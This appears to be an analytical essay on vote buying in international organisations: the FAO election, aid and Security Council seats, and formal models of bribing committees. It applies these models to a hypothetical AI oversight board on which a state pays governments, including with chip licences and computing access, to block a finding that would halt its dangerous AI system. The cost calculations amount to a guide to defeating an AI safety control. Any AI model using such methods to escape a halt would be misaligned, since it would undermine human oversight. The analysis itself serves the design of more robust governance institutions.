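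The timing is also less suspicious than some accounts suggest. FAO (2019) still listed Moungui as a candidate on 4 March, more than six weeks after Yang's visit, and Devex, a news site on international development, dates his withdrawal to that month. Good Authority, however, places the debt relief in the month before the withdrawal. If Biya had agreed in January to drop his candidate, he had no obvious reason to let the nomination stand past the 28 February deadline, unless he wanted to hide the connection.

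China had more leverage over Cameroon from the loans still owed than from those it had cancelled. AidData's *China Eximbank reschedules 18 government concessional loans and preferential buyer's credits* values the loans rescheduled in July at 148 billion francs, more than three times the sum cancelled in January. Cameroon was therefore waiting for a large decision from a Chinese state bank throughout the campaign. A government in that position might withdraw a rival candidate without being asked. The rescheduling also has an ordinary explanation, since Cameroon was in arrears and had proposed terms before Yang arrived.

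Moungui's withdrawal could have been worth far more to China than Cameroon's single vote. Qu received 108 of 191 votes, against 71 for Catherine Geslain-Lanéel of France and 12 for Davit Kirvalidze of Georgia, according to Oman Observer's *Qu Dongyu becomes first Chinese to head UN food agency FAO* (2019). He needed 96 to win in the first round. If an African candidate had stayed in the race and taken 13 of Qu's votes, the election would have gone to a second round, though Qu might well have won that too.

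Fewer rivals also made it easier for developing countries to unite behind Qu. China, India and Cameroon had all nominated candidates from the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. India withdrew its candidate on 13 June, and four days later the group endorsed Qu, the only one left (Lin 2019, *G77 & China Plenary members reached a consensus*). His opponents remained divided between two candidates backed by the United States and the European Union (Chadwick 2019, *Chinese candidate takes FAO top job amid US concerns*). Their combined 83 votes would still have left them 25 behind, so this division alone does not explain their defeat.

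The evidence for the other allegations is weaker. Good Authority cites American officials who said that China had threatened to cut off key exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay unless they backed Qu. Such a threat of retaliation would be serious for countries that sell China so much food. But the officials worked for a government that was campaigning against Qu, so their claim needs confirmation from one of the three countries.

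Critics also alleged that China wanted delegates to prove how they had voted. Chadwick describes an American paper that complained more generally of pressure on delegates and stressed that the ballot was secret. FAO tells delegates in one set of voting instructions to hand over phones and tablets before they enter the voting area. This makes it harder to photograph a ballot, but it does not show that anyone had asked for photographs.

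China's candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization lost in 2020, although Good Authority reported that China was offering investment and job opportunities to win votes. Either the offers were smaller than reported, or too few governments accepted them.

### Does aid help a country win a Council seat?

Two studies of aid and elections to the UN Security Council reached different but largely compatible results, because they measured different kinds of aid. *The Determinants of Election to the United Nations Security Council* (Dreher, Gould and colleagues, 2014) found that the aid candidates received, mainly from the United States, did not predict who won. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (Uzonyi, 2025) found that states that gave more aid won more often.

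Dreher, Gould and colleagues tested, among other things, whether a powerful donor gets its clients elected. They studied 180 elections between 1970 and 2005, only 36 of which were contested. In the others, a regional group put forward only as many candidates as there were seats, and the General Assembly confirmed the choice.

American economic aid gave candidates from developing countries no advantage. The only pattern found in all regions was that countries tended to take turns, though larger populations also helped in most. Countries that received American military aid did better in the 36 contested Assembly elections, but that is a small sample. The result also comes from a procedure that searched more than 400 possible variables, so chance could easily have produced some of the associations.

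Uzonyi's data cover 1960 to 2022 but include only about 20 states a year, because he uses aid that governments reported to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. His study therefore compares larger donors with smaller ones and cannot show how a country that gives no aid would fare. His estimates imply that doubling its aid would raise a donor's chance of election in a given year from the average of about 5.4 percent to about 6.3 percent.

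When two or more candidates competed, the one that had given more aid within its own region was more likely to win. Aid within the region made no clear difference when candidates ran unopposed, as expected if aid attracts votes, since an unopposed candidate needs them less. The effect appears only after the Cold War.

Still, Uzonyi mostly compares countries with one another. Generous donors may also have more embassies, better diplomats or a longer record of work at the UN, and any of these could win votes. He suggests that aid works partly by giving a country a reputation as a good international citizen. A government that votes for a donor because it admires the donor's record has not sold its vote, even if it benefited from the aid.

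### Turkey, Iceland and other campaigns

The 2008 contest between Turkey, Austria and Iceland for two Council seats shows more directly how aid can enter the bargaining. Turkey's aid had risen rapidly since it began its campaign in 2003. Uzonyi cites interviews in which Icelandic officials recalled that several governments told them exactly what Turkey had provided and asked whether Iceland could match it. Iceland's banks had just failed, and many ambassadors doubted that the country could increase its aid. Turkey won 151 of 192 votes in the first round.

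Officials from a losing campaign may prefer to blame money, and Turkey had also sent diplomats around the world and tried to improve relations with Greece and Armenia. But it is plausible that voters raised the subject themselves, since the seller of a vote has as much reason to open negotiations as the buyer, and a contested election gives the seller at least two possible buyers.

If donors buy votes shortly before elections, their aid should rise during campaigns. In *Do Countries Use Foreign Aid to Buy Geopolitical Influence?*, Reinsberg (2019) used news reports to identify which donors were campaigning between 1995 and 2016, and found no increase in their aid on average. This does not contradict Uzonyi, because a reputation for generosity may take years to build. A donor could also redirect existing aid towards swing members of the General Assembly without changing the total.

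Reinsberg did find that some kinds of donor increased their aid when they campaigned. Donors with long-established aid agencies gave more aid directly to other governments, while those with weaker governance gave more through international organisations, earmarked for particular purposes. The size of these increases is very uncertain. For direct aid, 25 years of experience was associated with about $200,000 of extra growth in aid under one method and about $50 million under another.

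His search of two decades of news coverage found 15 reports of explicit aid pledges in Council campaigns and 12 reports of offers of closer economic cooperation. Both counts are minimums, since governments have little reason to announce private deals. Japan, for example, committed its companies to invest $5.7 billion in infrastructure in Bangladesh while winning Bangladesh's support for a seat. Some governments traded votes instead. Australia obtained Rwanda's support for its bid by backing Rwanda's application to join the Commonwealth.

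### Nigeria and its neighbours

Nigeria has served on the UN Security Council five times, although African states are known for taking turns. An early draft by Anyiam-Osigwe (2025), *Does African Aid Buy UN Security Council Seats?*, examines whether Nigeria rewards the West African neighbours whose endorsement it needs. In 1976, Nigeria set up a fund at the African Development Bank that lends cheaply to poorer African countries, and the Nigerian government can approve or reject each project.

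In a typical year, nine percent of eligible West African countries received a loan from the fund, compared with eight percent of other eligible countries. While Nigeria sat on the Council, the figures were 13 percent and six percent. After adjusting for population, income and other differences, Anyiam-Osigwe's estimates imply that West African countries' odds of a loan in these years were about 2.3 times those of the others. Anyiam-Osigwe reports this ratio as 2.81, but that figure is the factor by which the ratio changed.

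The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the fund made fewer than 100 loans in more than 40 years, so a handful of decisions could account for it. Bank staff told Anyiam-Osigwe that Nigeria rarely used the fund for its own interests. A former Nigerian official thought that borrowers often made the first approach, similar to what the Icelanders described. The loans also came after the elections, so they could be promised payments, rewards that Nigeria had never promised, or favours to neighbours that asked at a good time.

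Nigeria's rivals have sometimes left the race, much as Cameroon's candidate did at FAO. Gambia gave up its bid for the 2014 term "in [the] face of Nigeria's diplomatic weight", according to a Nigerian newspaper that Anyiam-Osigwe quotes. Diplomatic weight need not involve money, since a small country may decide that it can't beat a neighbour with a far larger population.

### Promises that voters do not keep

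FAO elects its Council and Director-General by secret ballot, so a government can accept a benefit from one candidate and vote for another. Nobody can reliably calculate how often governments break their promises, because candidates seldom publish the promises they collect and the ballots do not show how each government voted.

Public endorsements give a rough idea of the gap. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, nearly all of which belong to FAO, and Lin described its endorsement of Qu as full. Yet Qu won only 108 votes. Even if no country outside the group supported him, at least 20 or so of its members did not vote for him. Some may never have agreed with the endorsement, so they did not necessarily break a promise. In 2000 Sudan lost the election for an African seat on the Council even though the Organization of African Unity, the continent's main regional body, had endorsed it.

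A candidate who expects defections has to collect more promises than the number of votes needed. Suppose each government that promises its vote has an 85 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, and the candidate gets no other votes. To be about 95 percent sure of the 96 votes Qu needed, the candidate would have to collect about 120 promises, a quarter more. If the candidate paid for each promise in advance, the cost would also rise by a quarter.

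A buyer cannot check how someone voted in a secret ballot, but can see whether a rival candidate who was paid to withdraw has left the race. A secret ballot for the AI board's Director General would therefore not stop State A from paying the strictest candidate to withdraw before the vote.

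## What a blocking coalition costs

To stop a threshold finding, a state must keep the yes votes below the required number. If a board has N members and a finding needs q yes votes, a blocking coalition needs N − q + 1 members. On the imagined AI board of 35, that means 18 under a simple majority (q = 18) and 12 under a two-thirds rule (q = 24).

Suppose that all 35 governments attend and that the board uses a fixed-count rule, which requires a set number of yes votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. State A, whose AI system faces a halt, can then pay other governments either to abstain or to vote no.

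### A single buyer

If all 35 governments would otherwise vote yes, and each wants $20 million to vote no, blocking costs State A $360 million under a simple majority rule (q = 18) and $240 million, a third less, under a two-thirds rule (q = 24).

The two-thirds rule saves State A a larger share of the cost when some governments would oppose the finding without being paid. With eight such opponents, State A needs ten more votes under a simple majority (q = 18), at a cost of $200 million, but only four under the two-thirds rule (q = 24), at a cost of $80 million. With 12, it can block the finding under the two-thirds rule without paying anyone.

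Governments also differ in how much they mind voting against a finding they believe. Suppose the least reluctant government would accept $2 million, the next $4 million, and so on up to $70 million for the most reluctant. If State A can pay each government the minimum it would accept, the cheapest 18 votes cost $342 million and the cheapest 12 cost $156 million. The two-thirds rule now cuts the cost by more than half, because State A no longer has to buy the six most expensive of those 18 votes.

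State A would pay much more if governments compared offers and all demanded the highest price it was paying. Eighteen votes at $36 million each would cost $648 million, and 12 votes at $24 million each would cost $288 million. A lone buyer that knows each government's price therefore has good reason to make its offers in private.

Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, found that when lobbyists can pay legislators different amounts, the largest payments go to those who slightly oppose what the lobbyist wants, because strong supporters need no money and strong opponents cost too much. On the AI board, State A would pay most to governments that lean slightly towards a yes.

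### A rival who bids last

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two competing vote buyers. The second sees the first's offers and can then bid for members of its coalition. In the simplest version of the model, members have no preference on the question and sell their votes to whoever offers more, or to the second buyer if the offers are equal. Each buyer bids once and knows how much the other is willing to spend.

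Let State C be a government that wants the finding to pass. It bids first, paying n governments the same sum, t, to vote yes. State A bids second and is willing to spend up to W. State C can work out what it needs to pay as follows:

1. State A needs N − q + 1 votes to block the finding.
2. State C has left N − n governments unpaid, and State A can have their votes for almost nothing.
3. State A must get its other votes from governments that State C has paid. It needs n − q + 1 of them and has to match t for each.
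4. State A will give up if this would cost it W or more, so State C must set t at W/(n − q + 1).
5. State C's total cost is n times t, or nW/(n − q + 1).

If W is $100 million and State C pays only 18 governments at q = 18, State A can block the finding by winning back any one of them. State C must therefore pay each of the 18 the full $100 million, or $1.8 billion in all. If it pays 19, State A has to win back two, so $50 million each is enough and the total falls to $950 million. The cost keeps falling as State C pays more governments:

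| Governments that State C pays | Cost at q = 18 | Cost at q = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18W | Too few votes to pass |
| 19 | 9.5W | Too few votes to pass |
| 24 | 3.43W | 24W |
| 25 | 3.13W | 12.5W |
| 30 | 2.31W | 4.29W |
| 35 | 1.94W | 2.92W |

The formula can also be written as W × (1 + (q − 1)/(n − q + 1)). The fraction shrinks as n grows, so paying all N members is cheapest, at a total cost of NW/(N − q + 1).

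State C would not reduce its total spending by paying some governments more than others, because State A would buy the cheapest votes, and their average price can't be higher than the average for all the votes. If the cheapest votes must cost State A at least W, State C spends least by making every payment equal.

The cost multiple is what the first bidder must spend to be safe, divided by what its rival is willing to spend. For State C, it is 1.94 at q = 18 and 2.92 at q = 24. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) gives the multiple for a simple majority as two, the value it approaches as a body grows.

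### When the blocker bids first

Now suppose State A bids first by paying n governments to vote no, and State C is willing to spend up to W in reply. State C needs q yes votes. It gets N − n of them for almost nothing and must buy the other n − N + q from governments that State A has paid. State A's cost is nW/(n − N + q), which is again lowest when it pays all N governments, for a total of NW/q.

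| Rule on a board of 35 | Votes needed to block | Cost multiple if supporters bid first | Cost multiple if blockers bid first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, q = 18 | 18 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Two thirds, q = 24 | 12 | 2.92 | 1.46 |

Under a simple majority, passing and blocking both take 18 votes, so the rule favors neither side. Under the two-thirds rule, supporters who bid first must spend twice as much as blockers who bid first to be sure of winning against the same opposing budget. If State C is willing to spend $100 million to pass the finding, State A can be sure of blocking it for $194 million under a simple majority and $146 million under the two-thirds rule.

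A supermajority rule makes blocking a finding cheaper because a smaller coalition can defeat it. A state facing a halt to its own system would therefore spend less to defeat a true finding. The rule does protect against one kind of vote buying, since a state that wanted to halt a competitor's harmless system would have to spend more to buy a false finding. A rule under which the finding stood unless a majority rejected it would shift both costs the other way.

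The gap grows when many governments are already committed. Suppose ten are committed to a yes and ten to a no, leaving 15 swing members. At q = 18, each side needs eight of the 15, and the cost multiple is 1.88 for whichever side bids first. At q = 24, supporters need 14 of the 15 and blockers need two. The multiple is 7.5 for supporters who bid first and 1.07 for blockers who bid first.

The voting rule similarly favoured opponents of the 2003 Iraq resolution, because its sponsors needed five of six swing members. If the six had been indifferent and no veto had been possible, sponsors who bid first would have had to spend three times what their opponents were willing to spend. Opponents who bid first would have had to spend only 1.2 times what the sponsors were willing to spend. The six were far from indifferent, so these figures measure only the advantage the rule gave the opponents.

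Both sides would rather bid last. If State C pays nobody, State A can buy 18 indifferent governments for almost nothing, so State C has to commit a large sum early or lose. Supporters of a halt may find this difficult because many governments would benefit from it and each might leave the others to pay, while State A would bear most of the cost of a halt.

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, the first bidder pays only if it can afford enough to deter its rival from bidding. Otherwise it stays out, and its rival wins for very little. A contest in which both states cared enormously about the result could therefore leave a record of payments by only one of them, or of hardly any payments.

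### Governments with views of their own

Most governments would care whether a dangerous AI system keeps running. Suppose each of the 35 prefers to vote yes and would want $5 million to vote no. State C bids first, and State A is willing to spend $100 million.

At q = 18, State A would have to spend $90 million to overcome the preferences of 18 governments. State C only has to make those 18 votes $10 million more expensive, which it can do by paying every government about $560,000, or $19 million in total. That is a tenth of what it would spend if the governments were indifferent. At q = 24, State A would have to spend only $60 million to overcome the preferences of 12 governments, so State C has to pay every government about $3.3 million, or $117 million in total.

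If each government wanted $5.6 million to vote no, State A could not afford to block the finding at q = 18, even if State C paid nothing. At q = 24, each government would have to want about $8.3 million for the same to be true. Governments' reluctance to vote against the evidence therefore saves supporters a great deal of money, but each government has to be more reluctant under the two-thirds rule.

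Paying everyone is no longer the best plan if some governments are strongly hostile. Suppose eight governments would each want $50 million to vote yes, while the other 27 are indifferent. At q = 18, State C can protect the finding by paying only the 27, for a total of $270 million. Paying all 35 would cost about $594 million, because State C would also have to overcome the eight governments' hostility.

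A bare majority is the cheapest coalition only when the remaining governments are extremely hostile. If 17 governments were hostile and 18 indifferent, paying only the 18 would cost $1.8 billion. State C would spend less by also winning over one hostile government, unless that government wanted more than $850 million. This fits Groseclose and Snyder's conclusion that buyers should rarely stop at a bare majority.

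*Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) shows how the best coalition size depends on preferences when the number of voters is finite, and identifies when the cheapest coalition is a bare majority and when it includes everyone. It also gives a counterexample to a condition that Groseclose and Snyder had claimed must hold whenever a bare majority is cheapest.

Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the counterexample in their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*. They showed that their result holds if some members of the winning buyer's coalition vote its way without being paid. That assumption fails on a board of indifferent governments, where State C pays all 35. The cost multiples for such a board are unaffected because they come from counting votes and do not depend on the disputed condition.

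### Bidders who can keep raising their offers

In Dekel and colleagues' model of a simple majority election, two buyers take turns bidding for votes for as long as they want. Neither can lower an offer, and the bidding ends after each has had a turn without changing who would win. Each buyer knows how much the voters prefer each outcome and, in the basic version, how much the other buyer values winning. The results depend heavily on when the buyers have to pay.

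With up-front payments, a buyer pays for votes even if it loses. Dekel and colleagues prove that the buyer with clearly more to gain wins and pays almost nothing, at most the smallest possible unit of money for each vote in a bare majority. The other buyer stays out because it would have to pay for any votes it bought even if it lost. If blocking is worth $1 billion to State A, the finding is worth $100 million to State C, and offers move in steps of $100,000, State A would win for no more than $1.8 million, or $100,000 for each of the 18 votes in a bare majority.

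When buyers promise payments that they owe only if they win, losing costs nothing, so the weaker buyer keeps bidding. The winner therefore promises roughly what its rival was willing to spend, adjusted for the voters' preferences. If the voters are indifferent, the cost multiple is close to one instead of 1.94, because neither buyer can count on making the final offer.

Voters' preferences matter in the contest of promises, and Dekel and colleagues note that this result extends to any voting rule. On the earlier board, where each government would want $5 million to vote no, State A has to overcome preferences worth $90 million at q = 18, or $60 million under the two-thirds rule (q = 24), and then outbid State C. If State C is willing to spend $100 million, State A needs about $190 million at q = 18 or $160 million at q = 24. The two-thirds rule still makes blocking cheaper, but only by $30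 million.

The timing of payment can change who wins. In one example, two of three voters prefer candidate X, by 3.1 and 2.1 units of money, and the third prefers candidate Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 units to X and 4.2 to Y. If the candidates promise payments, X wins, because Y has to spend part of its money overcoming a voter's preference for X. If they pay up front, the voters' preferences do not affect the result, and Y wins at a price of one unit per vote.

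The finding that votes cost almost nothing probably does not apply to a board of 35 governments. Dekel and colleagues assume that voters ignore the chance that their own vote will decide the result. This is sensible in a national election, but a government on a small board could easily cast the deciding vote. Their related work considers legislators who care how they vote even when the outcome is certain, and there the winner may have to pay substantial amounts up front. Governments that vote by show of hands are more like those legislators than like voters in a large election.

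### Paying extra for a decisive vote

A buyer with no rival can win a vote for almost nothing if it can make each member's payment depend on how the others vote. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004) shows this for committee members who oppose what the buyer wants but care only about the outcome and the money.

On the AI board, suppose each government would count the defeat of the finding as a $20 million loss. State A promises every government $1,000 for a no vote, plus $20 million if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each government faces one of two situations:

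- The other votes have already settled the result. Its own vote changes nothing, so it gains $1,000 by voting no.
- Its own vote will decide the result. Voting no costs it $20 million, but State A pays it $20 million plus $1,000.

Voting no is better in both situations, so all 35 governments vote no. None of their votes is decisive, and State A pays $35,000 to defeat a finding that every one of them wanted.

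The result holds for a committee of any size and under any voting rule except one that requires every member to agree to what the buyer wants. Switching between a simple majority and two thirds would make no difference. Talking beforehand would not help the governments either, because each would still gain by voting no, whatever they had agreed.

Member governments could protect themselves with a binding contract, such as one that fines any government that votes no. But Dal Bó points out that this requires members who can afford the fines and a reliable way to collect them.

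*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007), the published version, identifies the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. A buyer that can only pay a set amount for each vote, or only pay when it gets the outcome it wants, must fully compensate a bare majority. That would cost State A $360 million, or $20 million for each of 18 votes. At q = 24, where it needs 12 votes, the cost would be $240 million.

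The cost also rises if governments care how they vote, regardless of the result. Suppose that voting no against the evidence costs each government an extra $5 million in trust at home. At q = 18, State A could pay all 35 governments $5 million each and promise another $20 million for a decisive vote. No vote would be decisive, so it would pay only the $5 million each, or $175 million in total. Paying 18 governments $25 million each would cost $450 million. State A would choose the first option, and it would do the same at q = 24.

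State A needs a lot of money to make its nearly free offer believable. If exactly 18 governments voted no, all 18 votes would be decisive and State A would owe $360 million. A government that doubted State A's ability or willingness to pay that much would have no reason to accept $1,000.

A rival buyer would also undermine the scheme, although Dal Bó argues that the scheme can survive if entering the contest costs a rival even a small amount. No offer like this appears in the accounts of the votes on Iraq, Iran or shipping.

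### Members who do not know each other's price

A buyer may not need such complicated promises if members are unsure how the others will vote. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) studied a single buyer who publicly offers to pay members for their votes. Each member loses something if the buyer gets its way, but only that member knows how much. The others know only how likely each possible loss is. The buyer wants to be certain of winning even if the members settle on the voting pattern that is worst for it.

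In the simplest example, a buyer needs two votes from a body of three members. Each member's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one. If the buyer pays only two members, each can expect to cast a deciding vote, so the buyer has to cover the largest possible loss by paying each of them one, for a total of two.

If the buyer offers money to all three, a member's vote matters only when exactly one of the other two accepts. If members accept when their loss is below some level, v, the chance that exactly one of the other two accepts is 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is exactly v can therefore expect to lose v × 2v(1 − v) by accepting. This expected loss is highest, at 8/27, when v is 2/3.

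All three members will accept if each is offered slightly more than 8/27. The total is just over 8/9, less than half the cost of paying two members. Paying an extra member saves money because each vote is then less likely to change the outcome.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that a buyer who needs m votes should pay at least 3m/2 − 1 members, or every member if the body has fewer than that. In a large committee, this is about 50 percent more than the buyer needs. On the AI board, State A should pay at least 26 governments to get 18 no votes and at least 17 to get 12.

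The best number of governments to pay rises as members' possible losses become more varied. If each loss is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum, the buyer should pay every member. With a maximum of $20 million, the paper's formula gives a total cost to State A of about $48 million at q = 18, or $1.4 million per government, and about $34 million at q = 24. If State A paid only as many governments as it needed, it would have to offer each one the maximum, for a total of $360 million at q = 18 or $240 million at q = 24.

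In this model, a buyer who needs more votes does not always pay more. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the cost rises with the number of votes needed when that number is more than half, but a blocker at q = 24 needs only 12 of 35. The drop in cost from $48 million to $34 million therefore holds for this range of losses and might not hold for others.

The large discount depends on two conditions, one of which is that governments are uncertain about each other. Louis-Sidois and Musolff give an example in which three members all know that each would lose one half. The cheapest way to guarantee two votes is then to pay two members one half each, and including the third saves nothing.

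The other condition is that everyone can see the offers. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, shows that a buyer who makes secret offers has to pay the maximum to every member it needs. A member who receives a small offer in private will suspect that the buyer has approached only as many members as it needs, which would make that member's vote decisive.

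Private offers stop governments from demanding the highest price that anyone else gets, but a buyer may prefer public offers if it is more concerned with convincing governments that the result is already settled, which public offers can do. A public threat could have the same effect. When the United States published its list of penalties before the shipping vote of October 2025, every member could see that the others were under pressure too. A government that expected most of them to give in would have had less reason to risk punishment for a vote that would not change the result.

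### Which assumptions fit governments

All these models assume that buyers keep their promises. Governments that buy and sell votes have no court to enforce the deal, so the seller can take the money and vote the other way, or the buyer can refuse to pay after the vote.

A public vote protects the buyer, who can wait to see how a member votes before paying. The seller has to rely on the buyer's reputation for keeping its promises. Dal Bó suggests that a long-lived buyer could earn that reputation by dealing with many committees over the years, and Louis-Sidois and Musolff also appeal to repeated dealings. This fits a great power reasonably well, since it needs the support of the same governments in many organisations.

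Reputation is less likely to make a state keep its promises when the stakes of one vote are exceptionally high. A state trying to save its most valuable AI system might promise anything, then break its word and accept the damage to its reputation. Governments that anticipated this would demand payment before the vote, and some might then keep the money and vote yes anyway. State A would therefore have to buy a few spare votes, which would raise its costs under either rule.

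When votes are public, it is also unrealistic to assume that governments are indifferent to how they vote, because a government can gain or lose support at home by its vote, as Chile's did over Iraq. In Dal Bó's terms, a loss of support is a cost of casting the vote itself, and a buyer has to cover it even when the vote is not decisive. The estimates that put the price of a vote near zero are therefore probably too low for governments that vote publicly on a question their citizens care about.

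It is harder to say whether two bids or a long series is more realistic. Diplomats can go on making offers until the vote begins, which favours the long series that Dekel and colleagues model. But an aid package or a trade agreement may need approval from a legislature, so a government can't always answer a rival's offer within hours. In that case the last bidder has the advantage that Groseclose and Snyder describe. Voters may also tell the last bidder what offer it has to beat, as they told Iceland when it ran against Turkey for a Security Council seat.

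There is little direct evidence to decide between the models. Fehrler and Schneider (2019) describe *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* as the first empirical assessment of Groseclose and Snyder's model. Louis-Sidois and Musolff cite Fehrler and Schneider's experiments as evidence that supermajorities form. The large majorities common on the Security Council do not settle the question, because sponsors may also want extra votes for legitimacy.

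The models differ far more on the price of blocking than on the effect of the two-thirds rule. For the AI board, the rule lowers the price when State A is the only buyer and pays a set amount per vote, when State A and State C each bid once, and when they compete with promises. It has no effect when State A can reward decisive votes separately, and it doesn't raise the price in any of the examples.

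Groseclose and Snyder assume that each buyer knows the other's limit, which is especially doubtful for an AI halt. State C can only guess what State A would spend to avoid one, so to be safe it has to plan for the highest plausible figure. If it thinks the limit is between $500 million and $2 billion, it would need $3.9 billion under a simple majority and $5.8 billion under the two-thirds rule. State A would have good reason to exaggerate its limit, since a rival that believes it can't win may not bid.

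## AI chips, computing access and data centers as payment for votes

A state that leads in AI could pay for votes with goods and services worth far more to the recipient than they cost to provide. It could let its companies sell advanced chips to the recipient, offer remote access to computing power in a data center elsewhere, provide the use of a leading AI model, or encourage a company to build a data center in the recipient's territory. A government choosing between these and cash aid would consider how quickly it could deliver each one, whether it could withdraw the benefit later, and who would notice.

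| Payment | Who controls it | Time to grant | Can the buyer withdraw it after the vote? | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid | The government, often with its legislature | Months, or less if the money is already in the budget | Only what it has not yet paid | High |
| Chip export licence | The government | Days or weeks if officials hurry | Yes, for chips not yet delivered | Low |
| Remote computing | The data center's owner, within government rules | Days, if there is spare capacity | Yes, almost at once | Low |
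| Model access | The developer, within government rules | Hours | Yes, unless others already hold copies of the model | Low |
| Data center | The investing company, sometimes with a subsidy | Days to announce, a year or more to build | Easily before construction, partly afterwards | High |

The times are rough estimates. Licences and computing contracts are harder to see than aid because they involve commercial secrets, which governments usually protect.

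By controlling chip exports, a state creates licences that it can later trade for votes. An export licence is an unusual kind of payment because the recipient still buys the chips at full price. State A's chip makers profit from the sale, and State A gives up only what it gained by refusing to allow it. The main drawbacks for State A are that someone may pass the chips on to a rival and that fewer chips are left for other customers who wanted them.

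State A could also pay with the AI system under review by giving every board member free use of it before the vote. A threshold finding would trigger a halt and end the access, so State A would not have to check anyone's vote, carry out a threat or rely on a court to enforce the deal, which no court would do. But the incentive is weak, because State B keeps its access if the finding fails, even if it voted yes. If State B values the access at $30 million and thinks there is a one in ten chance that its vote will decide the result, the offer gives it an incentive worth only $3 million to vote no.

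### A licence as payment and threat

Suppose a company in State B needs 30,000 chips over three years, and State A licenses 10,000 a year. If the board votes during the second year, State A can offer to approve the next batch in return for State B's no vote. State A can use the same licensing decision to reward State B for complying or punish it for refusing, and it doesn't have to state the threat.

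State A can use the prospect of next year's export licence to influence one vote after another, whereas cash loses its influence once the recipient has spent it. Refusing a licence would normally cost State A's chip makers a sale, but when chips are scarce they can sell the batch to someone else, so the punishment costs them almost nothing.

US policy in November 2026 shows how quickly a government can create this kind of leverage. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department announced new licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, without giving the public prior notice or a chance to comment. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

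The department said it wanted to stop companies from diverting chips to China and other restricted countries. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that officials judge each application by whether the sale would be contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. They also consider how well the importing country enforces its own export controls. A country's votes are not among these criteria, but "foreign policy interests" is broad enough for an official to refuse a licence over a vote without saying so.

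A new licence requirement like this also makes it harder to distinguish payment from retaliation. If State A introduces one and then offers State B a licence in return for its vote, the licence benefits State B but only restores what State A took away.

*US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the rule's timing to diplomacy: President Trump was leaving for a meeting with President Xi Jinping, and he often makes technology threats before such meetings. But it also describes pressure on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip smuggling, which could explain the timing without any bargaining.

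The licence requirement exempts chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, if exporters meet reporting rules. An American cloud company could therefore keep expanding its data centers in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waited for permission. The threat to withhold licences would be weaker in a country that relied on American cloud companies, though those companies would then control much of its computing.

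State A also has less influence once the chips have arrived. In separate guidance in 2026, American officials told data center operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing installed chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026). That wording allows officials to change the policy later. State A might not get the chips back, but it could make them harder to repair or replace.

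### The American export program

The United States already has a program for offering AI goods to other governments. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes how groups of companies assemble packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, which American commercial diplomats then present to foreign buyers from a "menu". The SI in the program's name stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.

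Companies in the American AI Exports Program may get priority introductions to foreign governments, faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing. In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (International Trade Administration, 2026), the Commerce Department promised one or more of these benefits only when officials judge them to be in the American interest, and it did not guarantee anyone a licence or a loan.

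The published political conditions mostly concern China and other "countries of concern". Companies from those countries cannot take part, even as local partners. Applicants have a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from one of those countries. Officials selecting packages consider compliance with the program's rules, the president's policy goals, national security and cybersecurity.

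None of those four criteria concerns how the buyer's government votes in an international body. But officials have wide discretion over which deals to support. They could give priority to a swing member without changing the program's rules, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that decision from ordinary export promotion.

Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and occasional confusion in the program's rollout. Companies had submitted 78 applications by early July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), but Commerce did not name the first 33 groups until 16 November. A buyer that needed votes within a few weeks could not wait for a new package to go through this process, but it could still promise one from the existing menu.

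On 30 November the program was due to start accepting applications for single deals, which need not include every part of a package. Such a deal would suit a vote buyer better because it could cover exactly what one government wanted.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would make anyway. Similarly, State A can't buy State B's vote with a data center that State B expects a company to build anyway. State A would have to convince State B that the investment depended on its vote.

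### Pax Silica and access to computing

The US State Department also leads Pax Silica, a group of governments that cooperates on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. It has grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama among the governments due to join in June.

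At the Pax Silica Summit in June, 35 economies signed a joint statement on AI. In the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they support "pro-innovation regulation", meaning policies that advance technology and encourage investment. *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (Middle East AI News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to expand access to computing and data centers.

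The statement is closer to a political condition than anything in the export program's rules, because it combines a position on regulating AI with the prospect of access to computing. A signatory might cite it when voting against a halt. But a government can support innovation and still accept that a particular dangerous system has crossed a threshold. Critics also complain that Pax Silica isn't binding on anyone.

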